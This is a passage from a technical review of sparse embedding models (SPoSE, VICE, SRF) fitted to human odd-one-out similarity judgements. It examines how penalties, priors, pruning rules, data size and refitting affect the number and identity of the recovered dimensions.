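SPoSE's sparsity penalty increases with the sum of all the weights. When several non-negative tables fit the judgements equally well, the penalty favours the one with the smallest sum. It also affects how many columns remain, because a column shrinks towards zero if it improves the fit by less than it adds to the penalty.

### The smallest total weight

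In the food and dessert example, the weights in the original table add up to 6. After the 45-degree turn, each of the four foods has a total weight of 1.41, so the sum falls to 5.66. Both tables fit equally well, so SPoSE's objective is lower for the turned table, which has a "plain food" column but no separate column for desserts.

Between those two positions the sum is $6\cos\theta + 2\sin\theta$, which rises to 6.32 at about 18 degrees before it falls. When any two non-negative columns are turned, their sum follows part of a similar arch, so it is always lowest at an end of the permitted range, where turning further would make some weight negative. A penalty on the sum therefore produces zeros, and both ends can be local minima, each with its own pattern of zeros. Zheng and colleagues note that their optimiser probably finds only a local minimum, so a run that started near the original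 table might stay there even though the turned table has the smaller sum.

Which end has the lower penalty depends on the objects in the study. Suppose we add a carrot, with weights of 1 on "food" and 0 on "dessert". The original table now sums to 7 and the turned one to 7.07, so the penalty favours "food" and "dessert". With these weights, the original axes have the lower penalty whenever there are more than 1.41 plain foods for each dessert. It is hard to see why the way people think about cake should depend on which other objects the experimenter included.

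Factor analysts have studied the same tie-break. In *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using $L^p$ Losses and Related Inference Problems*, Liu, Wallin and colleagues (2022) prove that, under some uniqueness and continuity conditions, as the penalty shrinks to zero the penalised solution approaches the rotation with the smallest sum of absolute weights among all those that fit equally well. If every row of the true table has at most one non-zero weight, that rotation is the true one. The guarantee does not cover SPoSE's 49-column table, in which every object has at least three non-zero weights.

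Liu and colleagues also construct an example with seven items and two factors in which the smallest sum picks the wrong axes, and the resulting table has fewer zeros than the true one. Adding up the square roots of the weights instead recovers the true table. They found the two criteria gave similar results in most simulations and real datasets, and recommend starting with the plain sum. SPoSE would not fail on their example, because each factor has two pure items and non-negativity would fix the axes. Their method allows correlated factors and negative weights, which leaves more room for error. But if "food" and "dessert" are the true dimensions, the smallest sum can also pick the wrong axes among non-negative tables, as the version without the carrot shows.

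In practice the penalty is large enough to do more than choose a rotation. *Sparse estimation via nonconcave penalized likelihood in a factor analysis model* (2012) points out that sampling error prevents an estimated table from having a perfect pattern of zeros under any rotation. In one of its worked examples, rotating to the smallest sum made only one of six true zeros exactly zero. A stronger penalty produces more zeros but a less close fit to the data.

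The published penalty strengths are hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues used 0.008, and Hebart and colleagues used 0.00385 for the larger dataset. Muttenthaler, Zheng and colleagues (2022) give 5.75 for the smaller one in *Supplementary for "VICE"*, although they report searching the same range as the 2019 paper. These numbers must be on different scales, perhaps because one program sums the loss over trials or objects and another averages it.

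### Merging similar columns

Zheng and colleagues explain the disappearance of surplus columns with an argument about merging. Take two similar columns $X_1$ and $X_2$, and replace them with the single column $\hat X = (X_1 + X_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Its contribution to the similarities is

$$\hat X \hat X^\top = X_1X_1^\top + X_2X_2^\top - \tfrac{1}{2}(X_1 - X_2)(X_1 - X_2)^\top$$

The last term is small when the columns are similar, so the fit hardly changes, but the sum of the weights falls to $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, of its previous value. If this lowers the penalty by more than it worsens the fit, the objective is lower with one column than with two.

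Merging the two columns would barely reduce a penalty on the squared weights. The sum of the squared weights equals the sum of the diagonal of $XX^\top$, which rotation does not change. Merging amounts to rotating the two columns by 45 degrees and then deleting the second new column, $(X_1 - X_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Only the deletion reduces the penalty, and the deleted entries are close to zero. The penalty would also be the same for both versions of the food and dessert table, because they differ by a rotation, so it would not favour either.

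The ordinary penalty discourages the simplest kind of surplus column, which non-negativity alone cannot rule out. For example, splitting a "food" column with weights of 1 into two columns with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 raises the penalty for each food from 1 to 1.4.

Merging can also remove a real distinction. In the invented table below, most plants are green and most green things are plants.

| Object | Plant | Green | Merged column |
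|---|---|---|---|
| Fern | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Lettuce | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Cactus | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Tree stump | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Green bottle | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |

The merger reduces the sum of the weights from 8 to 5.66. Of the ten similarities between different objects, only the one between the tree stump and the green bottle changes, rising from 0 to 0.5. Only trials that show both objects count against the merger, and in the 2019 dataset an average pair appeared in just two or three trials.

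Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this disadvantage, but reply that real data may be insufficient to separate such similar dimensions anyway. That is reasonable if the only exceptions are one stump and one bottle, but a hundred brown plants and a hundred green artefacts would give 10,000 informative pairs. The reduction in penalty from merging two dimensions grows roughly in proportion to the number of objects, whereas the number of informative pairs grows with its square. A column may therefore mix "plant" with "green" only because the study had too few exceptions, or too few judgements about them.

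### Two priors

A penalty of $\lambda x$ on a weight $x$ is, apart from a constant, the negative logarithm of the exponential density $\lambda e^{-\lambda x}$. In Bayesian terms, SPoSE therefore has an exponential prior on each weight, with a density that is highest at zero and falls steadily as the weight increases.

Muttenthaler and colleagues argue that the penalty assumes the wrong distribution of weights. They plotted the fitted weights for the two most important SPoSE dimensions and found a tall spike at zero and a low, wide slab of larger values. They also distinguish a dimension's *relevance*, whether it applies to an object, from its *importance*, how much weight the object has on it. SPoSE controls both with one constant, $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ to get more zeros also shrinks the large weights, 6 to 11 of which account for most of the model's predictive performance for a typical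 object.

Their alternative, VICE (Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings), uses a *spike-and-slab* prior that mixes two normal distributions, both centred on zero:

$$p(x) = \pi\,\mathcal{N}(x;\,0,\,\sigma_{\text{spike}}^2) + (1-\pi)\,\mathcal{N}(x;\,0,\,\sigma_{\text{slab}}^2)$$

$\pi$ is the share of weights that come from the narrow spike rather than the wide slab. VICE sets negative values to zero before it calculates similarities. For THINGS, the settings that best predicted held-out choices were 0.125 for $\sigma_{\text{spike}}$, 0.5 for $\sigma_{\text{slab}}$ and 0.6 for $\pi$.

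The next table gives the penalty for a weight under each prior, defined as the negative log density at that weight minus its value at zero. We set $\lambda$ to 3.95 so that the penalty for a weight of 1 is the same under both priors.

| Weight | Exponential | Spike-and-slab |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 0.99 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 2.44 |
| 1 | 3.95 | 3.95 |
| 2 | 7.89 | 9.95 |

Under the exponential prior, the penalty is proportional to the weight. Under the spike-and-slab prior, the penalty is small for tiny weights but rises steeply as a weight leaves the spike. Increasing the weight from 0.5 to 1 then adds only 1.50 to the penalty, compared with 1.97 under the exponential prior. The spike-and-slab penalty rises steeply again for very large weights.

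This difference can change the axes. With these settings, the penalty on a weight well outside the spike is about 1.95 plus twice the square of the weight. Rotation does not change the sum of the squares, so the penalties on two rotated tables that fit equally well differ only because of how many weights lie outside the spike. The spike-and-slab prior therefore roughly counts the non-zero weights, which is close to what Thurstone wanted from simple structure.

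In the original food and dessert example, both tables have six non-zero weights, so the spike-and-slab prior is neutral between them, while the exponential prior favours the turned table. With five plain foods and four desserts, the exponential prior still favours the turned table, whose weights sum to 12.73 rather than 13, but the spike-and-slab prior favours the original table, which has 13 non-zero weights rather than 14. This calculation covers only the prior. VICE estimates a mean and a standard deviation for every weight instead of searching for a single best table, which could also affect the result.

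### Rules for discarding columns

After fitting, researchers still have to decide which of the shrunken columns to discard. Zheng and colleagues dropped columns with an average weight below 0.02. Hebart and colleagues dropped a column only if every weight in it was below 0.1. VICE uses its uncertainty estimates to count the objects in each column whose weight is reliably above zero, correcting for the number of objects tested, and drops any column with five or fewer such objects.

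These rules can give different results for the same column. Suppose 30 musical instruments each have a weight of 1 on a column and all other objects have a weight of 0. The average over the 1,854 objects is 0.016, so the 2019 rule would discard the column. The 2023 rule would keep it, and VICE would too if at least six of the weights were certain enough. Only the 2023 rule would keep a column on which just two objects had large weights.

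Muttenthaler and colleagues call SPoSE's threshold arbitrary, but their own limit of five objects is also a convention, borrowed from studies in which people list the properties of objects. The limit requires a larger share of the objects in a smaller dataset. The six objects needed to exceed it make up 0.3% of THINGS but 17% of a set of 36 foods they also analysed. SPoSE's 2019 threshold, an average weight of 0.02, is easier to meet when there are fewer objects. A THINGS column needs a total weight of 37 to reach it, while a column in the food set needs only 0.72, which two foods with weights of 0.4 would exceed.

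### Different counts with similar accuracy

Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted VICE and SPoSE to the same three datasets, 20 times each, and pruned each model by its own rule. Mahner and colleagues later compared SRF with the published 66-dimensional SPoSE table on the larger THINGS dataset. In the table below, the counts for VICE and the SPoSE models fitted alongside it are averages over the 20 runs.

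| Judgements | Dimensions | Accuracy | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS, about 1.5 million | VICE 44, SPoSE 52 | 63.8%, 63.7% | 67.3% |
| 2,372 adjectives, about 800,000 | VICE 21, SPoSE 22 | 55.9%, 56.2% | 60.7% |
| 36 foods, all possible triplets | VICE 5, SPoSE 16 | 69.3%, 69.8% | – |
| THINGS, 4.7 million | SRF 35, SPoSE 66 | 63.97%, 64.12% | 67.67% |

No difference in accuracy between VICE and SPoSE was statistically significant. The difference of eight dimensions on THINGS is too large to come from random starting points, since the count had a standard deviation of less than 2 for each method. SPoSE's count also changed, from 49 in the 2019 paper to an average of 52 when Muttenthaler and colleagues refitted it to essentially the same data with their own choice of penalty. On the food set, the pruning rules probably explain part of the gap between 5 and 16 dimensions, because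 VICE requires six reliable foods in a column and SPoSE's rule could accept two.

Accuracy on random triplets is a poor guide to the number of dimensions, because a narrow dimension affects few of them. Only about one random triplet in 1,330 contains two or more of the 30 musical instruments. A test set of 1,000 random triplets, like the one used for the first row of the table, would contain fewer than one such triplet on average. Accuracy on that set can't show whether the instrument column is worth keeping, so equal accuracy is weak evidence for either the smaller or the larger count. Triplets drawn from within a category would test narrow dimensions much better.

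The number of dimensions can also vary within one method. Filip, Lukavský and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials*, showed people videos of 30 wood veneers and asked which of two samples looked more like a third. They collected four answers to each of 1,218 triplets and fitted VICE with many combinations of learning rate and prior settings. The resulting models had between 4 and 14 dimensions, and the five best had between 5 and 9. The best model had nine dimensions and predicted 76.9% of held-out answers, compared with 50% for guessing and a noise ceiling of 82%.

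Filip and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the dimensions was "highly preserved" across models. Their evidence is that the similarity matrices of the other four top models had an average correlation of 0.922 with that of the best one. Rotating the dimensions leaves a similarity matrix unchanged, so this is good evidence that the similarities between the veneers were preserved but weak evidence that the dimensions were. Elsewhere they put the number of dimensions at "five to 10", which fits the evidence better than nine does.

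### How SRF chooses the number

SRF has no sparsity penalty. For a given number of columns $r$, it looks for the non-negative weights $w_{if}$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{observed}} \left(s_{ij} - \sum_{f=1}^{r} w_{if}\,w_{jf}\right)^2$$

It then chooses the $r$ that best predicts similarities left out of the fit. The counts of 35 and 66 therefore come from different methods. They also come from fitting different targets, because $s_{ij}$ is a smoothed proportion of the trials in which people kept a pair together, whereas SPoSE fits similarities that pass through a softmax.

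If the third object is unrelated to the other two, SPoSE similarities of 0, 2 and 4 correspond to proportions of 0.33, 0.79 and 0.96. Proportions therefore compress the differences among very similar objects, the differences that narrow dimensions tend to describe. This could lead SRF to find fewer dimensions even if both methods worked perfectly.

The proportions are also well above zero even for unrelated objects, because every trial keeps one pair out of three and the raw proportions therefore average about a third. To reproduce this, nearly every pair of objects must share at least one column. If SRF does this with a single column on which every object has weight, the supports of all the other columns lie inside that column's support. This nested pattern lets the axes rotate, and SRF has no penalty that favours one of the resulting tables over the others.

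In ordinary cross-validation, a researcher hides a random fifth of the similarities, fits the model to the rest and checks how well it predicts the hidden ones. Mahner and colleagues argue that this would overestimate the number of dimensions because the entries of a similarity matrix are not independent. THINGS has 1.72 million pairs of objects, but a matrix of rank 35 has only about 64,000 free numbers, so the visible four-fifths contain more than 20 times as many entries as there are free numbers.

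With error-free data, the visible entries would normally determine the hidden ones exactly, through formulas like the one that recovers the missing diagonal. The prediction error would then be zero at the correct number of columns and at every larger number, so the error curve would have no single lowest point. With noisy data, Mahner and colleagues argue, a model with too many columns can score well by matching values that the training entries already imply. *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization* (2009) describes a related pattern, in which hiding too little of a matrix tends to cause overfitting and hiding too much tends to cause underfitting.

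To remedy this, SRF trains on less of the matrix. It first finds how many of the matrix's leading eigenvectors, its main directions of variation, stay stable when random entries are missing. It then finds the smallest share of entries that preserves at least 90% of the strength of those directions. Before cross-validation, it discards enough entries that each training set contains about that share, then cross-validates as usual on the rest.

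For the THINGS choices, the calibrated training share was 65%, compared with 80% in ordinary five-fold cross-validation. That still leaves about 1.1 million entries to estimate 64,000 free numbers. Mahner and colleagues say their scheme keeps each training set below the point at which the visible entries determine the hidden ones. But the theory they cite gives that point only up to an unspecified constant, so it is unclear whether 65% is low enough. In simulations with a known number of dimensions, their procedure was more accurate than the scree test and parallel analysis, two common methods that count dimensions from eigenvalues. They did not compare it with ordinary cross-validation, so the simulations do not show how much calibrating the training share helps.

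The argument also does not directly show that 66 dimensions are too many. Hebart and colleagues set the strength of the penalty by cross-validation on the choices and then counted the columns that remained, rather than choosing the number by hiding entries of a similarity matrix. Some of the 66 could still describe noise, even if they look meaningful, but showing that they do would require other evidence.

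### How much a wrong count matters

Mahner and colleagues derive a minimum relative squared error of $(1 - (r_2/r^*)^{1/4})^2$ for a model that uses $r_2$ columns when the right number is $r^*$. If $r^*$ were 35 and $r_2$ were 66, this minimum would be about 3%, but the actual error could be higher. In the plant and green example, replacing the two true columns with the merged one gives an error of 64% by the same measure, while the formula gives a minimum of 2.5%. The two true columns overlap more than the theorem allows, but the example illustrates how far the error can exceed such a minimum.

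The derivation also contradicts itself whenever $r_2 \neq r^*$, which is exactly the case the bound is supposed to cover. It assumes that the two tables have the same expected similarity matrix, including the diagonal. The diagonal adds up to the sum of the squared weights, so the expected value of this sum must be the same for both tables. But a later step concludes that the two sums differ by a factor of $\sqrt{r_2/r^*}$.

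A more direct test would be to check which of SRF's 35 columns correspond to any of SPoSE's 66. Mahner and colleagues report that SRF matches SPoSE's correlation of 0.90 with the separate similarity data for 48 objects, but any rotation of the 35 columns would give the same correlation.

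## How the amount and kind of data change the dimensions

SRF and SPoSE produced different numbers of dimensions from the same judgements. SPoSE's count also rose from 49 to 66 when the number of judgements tripled, partly because a prior's influence changes as data accumulate.

### Priors and small samples

A prior enters the objective once, while every judgement adds its own term to the log-likelihood. Near its best-fitting value $\hat x$, the log-likelihood for a single weight is roughly a parabola, $-\tfrac{1}{2}nI(x-\hat x)^2$, where $n$ is the number of judgements and $I$ is the average information that one judgement carries about the weight. With a penalty of $\lambda x$, the best value becomes

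$$x = \max\left(0,\; \hat x - \frac{\lambda}{nI}\right)$$

Suppose $\hat x$ is 0.4, $\lambda$ is 4 and $I$ is 0.1. With 80 judgements, the penalty lowers the weight by 0.5, so it ends at zero. With 800 judgements, the penalty lowers it by only 0.05, so it ends at 0.35. A faint dimension can be missing from a small study and present in a large one, even if the people in both studies use it equally.

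The influence of VICE's prior shrinks automatically as the dataset grows, because Muttenthaler and colleagues divide its term in the objective by $n$, the number of judgements. The influence of SPoSE's penalty probably shrinks only if researchers choose a smaller $\lambda$ for a larger dataset. If the 2019 value of $\lambda$, 0.008, had applied once to the whole dataset, a weight of 1 would have added 0.008 to the objective, while a single judgement predicted at random adds $\log 3$, or 1.10. A penalty that weak could hardly have emptied 41 of the 90 starting columns. Presumably the program averaged the loss over judgements or added the penalty to every batch, and either choice makes the penalty grow in proportion to the number of judgements.

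Muttenthaler and colleagues tested VICE and SPoSE on small samples. They divided the training set of about 1.3 million THINGS judgements into equal parts of 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%, and fitted both methods to each part from 20 random starts. A 5% part has about 65,000 judgements, fewer than the 81,576 weights in a table with 44 columns, and most pairs of objects never appear together in it.

With 5% of the data, SPoSE predicted new choices only slightly better than guessing. With 10%, its accuracy varied widely depending on the model's starting point and the subset of data used. VICE did much better than guessing at both sizes and varied little, and the differences between the methods were statistically significant. With all the data, the two methods were about equal in accuracy and in how closely they matched the spread of people's answers. On a measure of mismatch where random guessing scores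 0.366, VICE scored 0.100 and SPoSE 0.103.

One possible reason for SPoSE's failure is that its weights can get stuck at zero. Similarities are products of weights, so when all the weights are tiny, doubling them quadruples the improvement in fit but only doubles the penalty. Close to zero, the penalty always outweighs the improvement, so a run that drifts there stays there and predicts a probability of one third for every pair. A stronger penalty widens the range of weights where this happens, which would also explain why some starts did so much worse than others. Muttenthaler and colleagues list the best settings only for the full datasets, so SPoSE may have done badly partly because its penalty was too strong for the small ones.

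These tests are a good reason to prefer VICE for studies with tens or hundreds of participants. But they measure prediction, which doesn't change when the axes are rotated, so they don't show that VICE finds better axes in small samples.

### From 49 dimensions to 66

By 2020 SPoSE's accuracy had stopped improving as judgements accumulated, but the number of dimensions was still rising. Hebart and colleagues therefore tried to predict where it would stop before they collected more data. They took samples of 100,000 judgements, 200,000 and so on up to 1.4 million, with four embeddings at each of the 14 sizes. To the average number of dimensions at each size $x$ they fitted the curve

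$$a + b\,e^{-cx}$$

When the curve is rising, $b$ is negative and the curve approaches the ceiling $a$. The estimated ceiling was 67.54 dimensions, and resampling the embeddings 1,000 times gave a 95% interval of 61.94 to 74.82. For a dataset of 4.5 to 5 million judgements, the curve predicted about 66.5 dimensions. These figures imply that the distance to the ceiling halves roughly every 0.8 million judgements.

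The researchers then collected more judgements, bringing the total to 5.5 million from 14,025 workers. They discarded 15% of these because workers had answered too quickly or repetitively, or had given inconsistent personal details. The final model, the most reproducible of 72 fits, had 66 dimensions.

Few studies of this kind make a numerical prediction, and this study's was correct to within one dimension. That is strong evidence that the growth in SPoSE's dimension count was slowing. The evidence for a ceiling is weaker, because an exponential curve of this form always levels off. A power law drawn through the two published counts has no ceiling and would reach 79 dimensions at twice the present amount of data. The counts from the 14 sample sizes could help distinguish the two curves, but Hebart and colleagues report only the exponential fit.

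### What the extra judgements added

Many of the 66 dimensions closely resemble the earlier 49. Some of the new ones came from splitting a mixed dimension, as when "plant-related" and "green" separated. Others cover a narrower group, such as "dessert" where the earlier table had "food".

"Plant-related" and "green" may have split only in the larger dataset because the smaller one had too few judgements about exceptions, such as brown plants and green bottles, to separate them. Narrower groups such as desserts need more data for a similar reason. In a category with 30 members, nearly every trial that shows two of them has a third object from outside the category, and people will usually pair the two members whatever the finer differences between them. A random sample of 1.45 million triplets would contain only about six made up entirely of members, and a sample of 4.7 million would contain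 about 18.

Accuracy on random triplets did not improve. It was 64.60% for the original model and 64.13% for the new one, with noise ceilings of about 68% to 69% for both. Since narrow dimensions affect few random triplets, Hebart and colleagues also compared the models with eight existing sets of similarity ratings for animals, foods, fruit, vegetables, furniture and vehicles. They calculated each model's similarity for a pair of objects using only third objects from the same category. The new model's similarities matched the ratings better in seven of the eight sets, and the average correlation rose by 0.041.

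This is better evidence than overall accuracy, but it has limits. Some of the sets are small. The furniture ratings, for example, cover 81 images but only 12 kinds of furniture. The new model also has more columns and learned every weight from three times as much data, so the old dimensions might have predicted the ratings better too if their weights had been more precise. Fitting a 49-column model to all 4.7 million judgements would show how much of the gain came from the new columns.

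### Finer structure or a smaller penalty

The larger dataset may have revealed a distinction between desserts and other foods that people always made. Alternatively, 66 may just be the number of columns left at this sample size and penalty. Changes in the settings support the second explanation. The penalty fell from 0.008 to 0.00385, less than half its former value if the two numbers are on the same scale, and the rule for discarding columns also changed.

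The smaller penalty may be a result of having more data. Zheng and colleagues tried values from 0.0070 to 0.0100, and 0.008 predicted held-out choices best, so with the smaller dataset a slightly lighter penalty made predictions worse. More judgements leave less noise to suppress, so a lighter penalty can do best in cross-validation, and more columns then survive. If so, the extra columns improve prediction as a group, though any one of them could still be noise. If the old dataset were refitted with the new penalty and pruning rule and about 60 columns survived, that would mean most of the growth came from the settings.

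The two readings can both be true. Given the within-category results, the larger dataset probably captured real distinctions, but how many of these become separate dimensions still depends on the sample size, the penalty and the pruning rule.

More data can also show that another column is needed without showing which one. In the earlier food and dessert example, no single column can reproduce all the similarities, so enough judgements would show that a second is needed. But "food" with "dessert" fits exactly as well as "plain food" with a food column in which desserts count double. The appearance of a "dessert" column in 2023 is therefore much stronger evidence that people find desserts especially alike than that "dessert" is one of the axes they use.

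### No clear edge at 66

Gauthaman and Bonner (2025), in *Shared high-dimensional latent structure in the neural and mental representations of objects*, ran principal component analysis on the 66-column table for 720 of the objects. The variance of successive components followed a power law all the way to the last one, with the $k$-th component's variance roughly proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$ for some constant $\alpha$. If people used a fixed number of dimensions, we might instead expect the structure in their judgements to drop off sharply after that number. Rotating the table would not change the component variances, so the result concerns the similarities rather than the named columns.

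A power law has no natural stopping point, so any count of dimensions depends on a cut-off. If $\alpha$ were 1.5, for example, 17 of the 66 components would explain 90% of the variance, 30 would explain 95%, and 55 would explain 99%. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) also needed 30 to pass 95% in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*. A researcher could defend any of these counts, but none of them would be the number of dimensions in people's minds.

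The analysis used SPoSE's table rather than the raw judgements, so it cannot reveal structure that the penalty had removed. Gauthaman and Bonner expect the power law to continue well beyond 66 dimensions once the sparsity and non-negativity constraints are relaxed, but they have not yet tested this on the judgements. They found reliable signals on about 1,000 dimensions in brain scans of people looking at the same objects. But people picking an odd one out may use only a small part of the information in their visual cortex, so the scans don't establish how many dimensions the judgements have.

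A long tail is compatible with the ceiling of 67.54, because a penalty that is fixed per judgement could produce a ceiling by itself. The total penalty would then grow in proportion to the data, and a distinction that improves the fit too little per judgement would never get its own dimension, however many judgements researchers collected. In describing the extrapolation, Hebart and colleagues do not state whether the penalty varied with the sample size. The curve may therefore have been approaching the limit of what SPoSE keeps at a given penalty, with further distinctions left out.

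### How many judgements are enough

Muttenthaler and colleagues derived a sample size that guarantees a certain quality of prediction, for SPoSE as well as VICE. They first round every weight to one of $k+1$ evenly spaced levels. With $m$ objects and $d$ dimensions there are then $(k+1)^{md}$ possible tables, a huge but finite number. For any one table, the chance that its error rate on the sample is misleading by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. Multiplying this by the number of tables limits the chance that any of them is misleading. To keep that chance below $\delta$, a study needs

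$$n \ge \frac{md\,\log(k+1) + \log(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

(The printed proposition subtracts the two error rates in the wrong order, but the same proof covers the useful direction, in which the true error rate is not much worse than the one on the sample.)

The paper suggests a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, a $\delta$ of 0.001 and a $k$ of 4. For 1,854 objects and 50 dimensions this gives

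$$n \ge 50 \times (1854 \times 50 \times \log 5 + \log 1000) \approx 7.5 \text{ million}$$

For 66 dimensions the figure is 9.8 million, more than twice the size of the largest THINGS dataset. The chosen $k$ is also rather low. The largest weights in VICE's tables were close to 2.7, so covering them in steps of 0.5, the paper's own example, would take a $k$ of 6. This raises the requirement for 50 dimensions to 9.0 million. Halving the tolerance to 0.05 would quadruple the requirement.

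A model can miss the target and still predict well. The bound is very cautious because it has to hold for every possible table, including absurd ones. With 4.1 million training judgements, it guarantees only that the 66-dimensional model's accuracy on new trials is within about 16 percentage points of its accuracy on the training trials. Hebart and colleagues also held out about 450,000 judgements, which measure the model's accuracy to within a small fraction of a percentage point. The bound is more useful for planning a study, before there are any data to hold out.

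Studdiford and colleagues used a different rule to decide how many judgements to collect from each language model. For 128 concepts and 30 dimensions, they give a minimum of 26,900, whereas the VICE bound gives 309,000. But their printed formula, $n\,d\,(\log_2 n)^2$, where $n$ is now the number of concepts, gives about 188,000. Their figure matches the formula without the square. For 50 dimensions of the 1,854 THINGS objects, the formula gives 1.0 million judgements without the square and 10.9 million with it.

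Neither rule can determine the axes. The VICE bound concerns how often a table predicts the wrong pair, and the two versions of the food and dessert table predict the same pair on every trial. The bound can't determine the number of dimensions either, because a researcher has to choose $d$ before calculating $n$.

### Objects, pictures and words

The dimensions also depend on what people compare. "Food" is a dimension of THINGS because most of the objects are not food. If all the objects were foods, the "food" column would be constant and would not change any prediction. When Muttenthaler and colleagues analysed judgements of 36 foods, the dimensions appeared to represent properties such as fried, sweet, fruit and vegetable.

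The table below compares four studies. The third column is an average that assumes every pair was equally likely to appear.

| Items | Judgements | Trials per pair | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,854 object photographs (2019) | 1.45 million | 2.5 | 49 |
| 1,854 object photographs (2023) | 4.70 million | 8 | 66 |
| 1,388 object nouns | 1.3 million | 4 | 50 |
| 600 photographs of materials | 1.8 million | 30 | 36 |

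The materials study, *Core dimensions of human material perception*, had by far the most trials per pair and found the fewest dimensions, among them "green" and "repetitive". The number of dimensions therefore cannot depend only on the amount of data. People probably have fewer ways to tell items apart when the range of items is narrower, although differences in fitting and pruning could also contribute.

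*Comparing the Multidimensional Mental Representations of Object Images and Object Nouns* (Stoinski, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the odd-one-out task with nouns in place of pictures. The nouns produced 50 dimensions, compared with 49 for photographs, and these captured 94% of the variance that any model could explain. A few of the noun dimensions were visual and related to shape, but none covered colour or texture. The similarities from nouns and from pictures correlated at 0.83, so the two formats share much of their structure, but the list of object dimensions still depends on which format a researcher uses.

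Dimensions learned from judgements of photographs partly describe the particular pictures. The THINGS task used one photograph for each of the 1,854 objects. If the bottle in the photograph is green, "bottle" will get weight on "green", and a different photograph could remove that weight.

The form of the question may also affect how many dimensions a study finds. Some studies name a reference object and ask which of two others is more like it. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that people then judge both objects by the reference object's most prominent feature, whereas the odd-one-out task makes them compare all three pairs. If so, the odd-one-out task should reveal more dimensions, but they did not test this.

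### Whose dimensions they are

The participants were online workers in the United States, and THINGS draws its objects from American English nouns. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that a chef might sort foods differently from other people and that a linguist would probably have a more complex representation of adjectives. Hebart and colleagues recorded the ages of more than half of their participants, so researchers could use the larger dataset to compare age groups.

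A single table for everyone also hides differences between individuals. To measure them, Hebart and colleagues showed people some triplets twice and showed the same triplets to many people. Individuals gave the same answer both times in 86.34% of cases. Across people, the most popular answer to a triplet got about 68% of the choices on average. The repeated triplet came 16 to 20 trials after the original, about a minute later, so some participants may have remembered their answer. Hebart and colleagues therefore treat 86% as an upper limit.

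The two percentages may also measure slightly different things. If the 86% is the rate at which a second answer matched the first, it should be compared with the rate at which two different people agree. When 68% of people choose one pair and the rest split evenly between the other two, two people picked at random agree only 51% of the time. The gap between self-consistency and agreement with others could then be wider than the published one.

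SPoSE treats differences between people and inconsistency within one person as the same randomness, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose participants see a tomato, a lipstick and a rock. Half of them go by colour and pair the tomato with the lipstick 90% of the time, while the other half go by what they could throw and pair it with the rock 90% of the time. Each person would give the same answer twice about 82% of the time. In the pooled data, the two pairings get 47.5% each, as they would if every person went by colour half the time and by throwing the other half. The fitted table would give the tomato weight on both dimensions, though each person relies mainly on one.

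The 66 dimensions could therefore be drawn from many people, each of whom uses only some of them. They could also leave out dimensions that matter a lot to a few people and not at all to the rest. The present data can't provide a separate table for each person, because the average participant answered about 380 trials and a 66-column table has 122,364 weights. Hebart and colleagues suggest that future work should focus on individual differences and on similarity within categories rather than on enlarging the pooled dataset.

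## Whether the same dimensions return when the model is refitted

Researchers can also refit the model to the same judgements with the same settings. If a "dessert" dimension appears in one run but not in the next, it would be rash to treat it as one of the dimensions people use.

### Why two runs can differ

SPoSE starts from random weights and improves them in small steps, each based on a random batch of judgements. Its objective is non-convex, so it can have several local minima. Zheng and colleagues explain that the random start and the order of the batches affect which one a run reaches.

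In the food and dessert example, the penalty is lowest at the two ends of the permitted 45-degree range and peaks about 18 degrees into it. If starting angles were spread evenly over the range, 41% of runs would end at the original table and 59% at the turned one, which has a "plain food" column and a column of all foods in which desserts count double. Two runs on the same judgements would then agree only about half the time.

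SRF's objective is also non-convex, and Mahner and colleagues note that its runs can end at distinct solutions that fit about equally well.

### Matching the columns

The order of the columns is arbitrary, so before comparing two runs a researcher has to decide which column corresponds to which. The simplest rule matches each column to the one in the other run that correlates with it most strongly across objects. Muttenthaler and colleagues used this rule on 20 runs. For each dimension, they averaged the correlations with its matches in the other 19 runs and counted it as reproduced if the average was above 0.8.

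Best-match scoring can count one dimension twice. Suppose one run produces the original food table and another produces the turned one. Across the five objects in that example (bread, apple, cake, ice cream and a hammer), the columns of the two tables correlate as follows.

| | Plain food | All foods, desserts double |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Dessert | −0.67 | 0.87 |

"Food" and "dessert" both correlate most strongly with the same column of the second run, and both correlations just pass the threshold (the 0.80 is 0.802 before rounding). The first run therefore scores two out of two, although the second run has no separate column for desserts. In the other direction, "plain food" has no correlation above 0.41, so the second run scores only one out of two.

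One-to-one assignment prevents this by using each column only once. Pairing "food" with "plain food" and "dessert" with the double-dessert column gives a total correlation of 1.28, while the opposite pairing gives 0.13. The better pairing has one match above 0.8, so the score is one out of two in both directions. With 49 columns there are about 6 × 10<sup>62</sup> possible pairings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

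One-to-one assignment can be too strict when one run splits a dimension that another run keeps whole. If one run has separate "plant" and "green" dimensions and the other has only a merged one, only one of the two can be matched to the merged dimension, and the other is left unmatched or matched to an unrelated dimension.

Both rules pick the highest correlations available, so some matches will look good by chance. Researchers can avoid this by matching the columns on half the objects and calculating the correlations on the other half. This matters most in small studies. The highest correlation expected by chance would be about 0.3 with 36 foods and 16 unrelated columns to choose from, but only about 0.05 with 1,854 objects and 49 unrelated columns.

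### How many dimensions return

Zheng and colleagues fitted SPoSE 12 times with the same settings, and the runs had between 47 and 50 dimensions. On average, 38.75 of these, or roughly four in five, could be matched between two runs with a correlation of at least 0.8. The paper's description of the dimensions as "highly reproducible" is therefore fair for most of them, but about ten in a typical run had no match that close in another run.

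The comparison between VICE and SPoSE covered three datasets. The table gives the percentage of dimensions that returned, with the approximate number this represents.

| Judgements | VICE | SPoSE |
|---|---|---|
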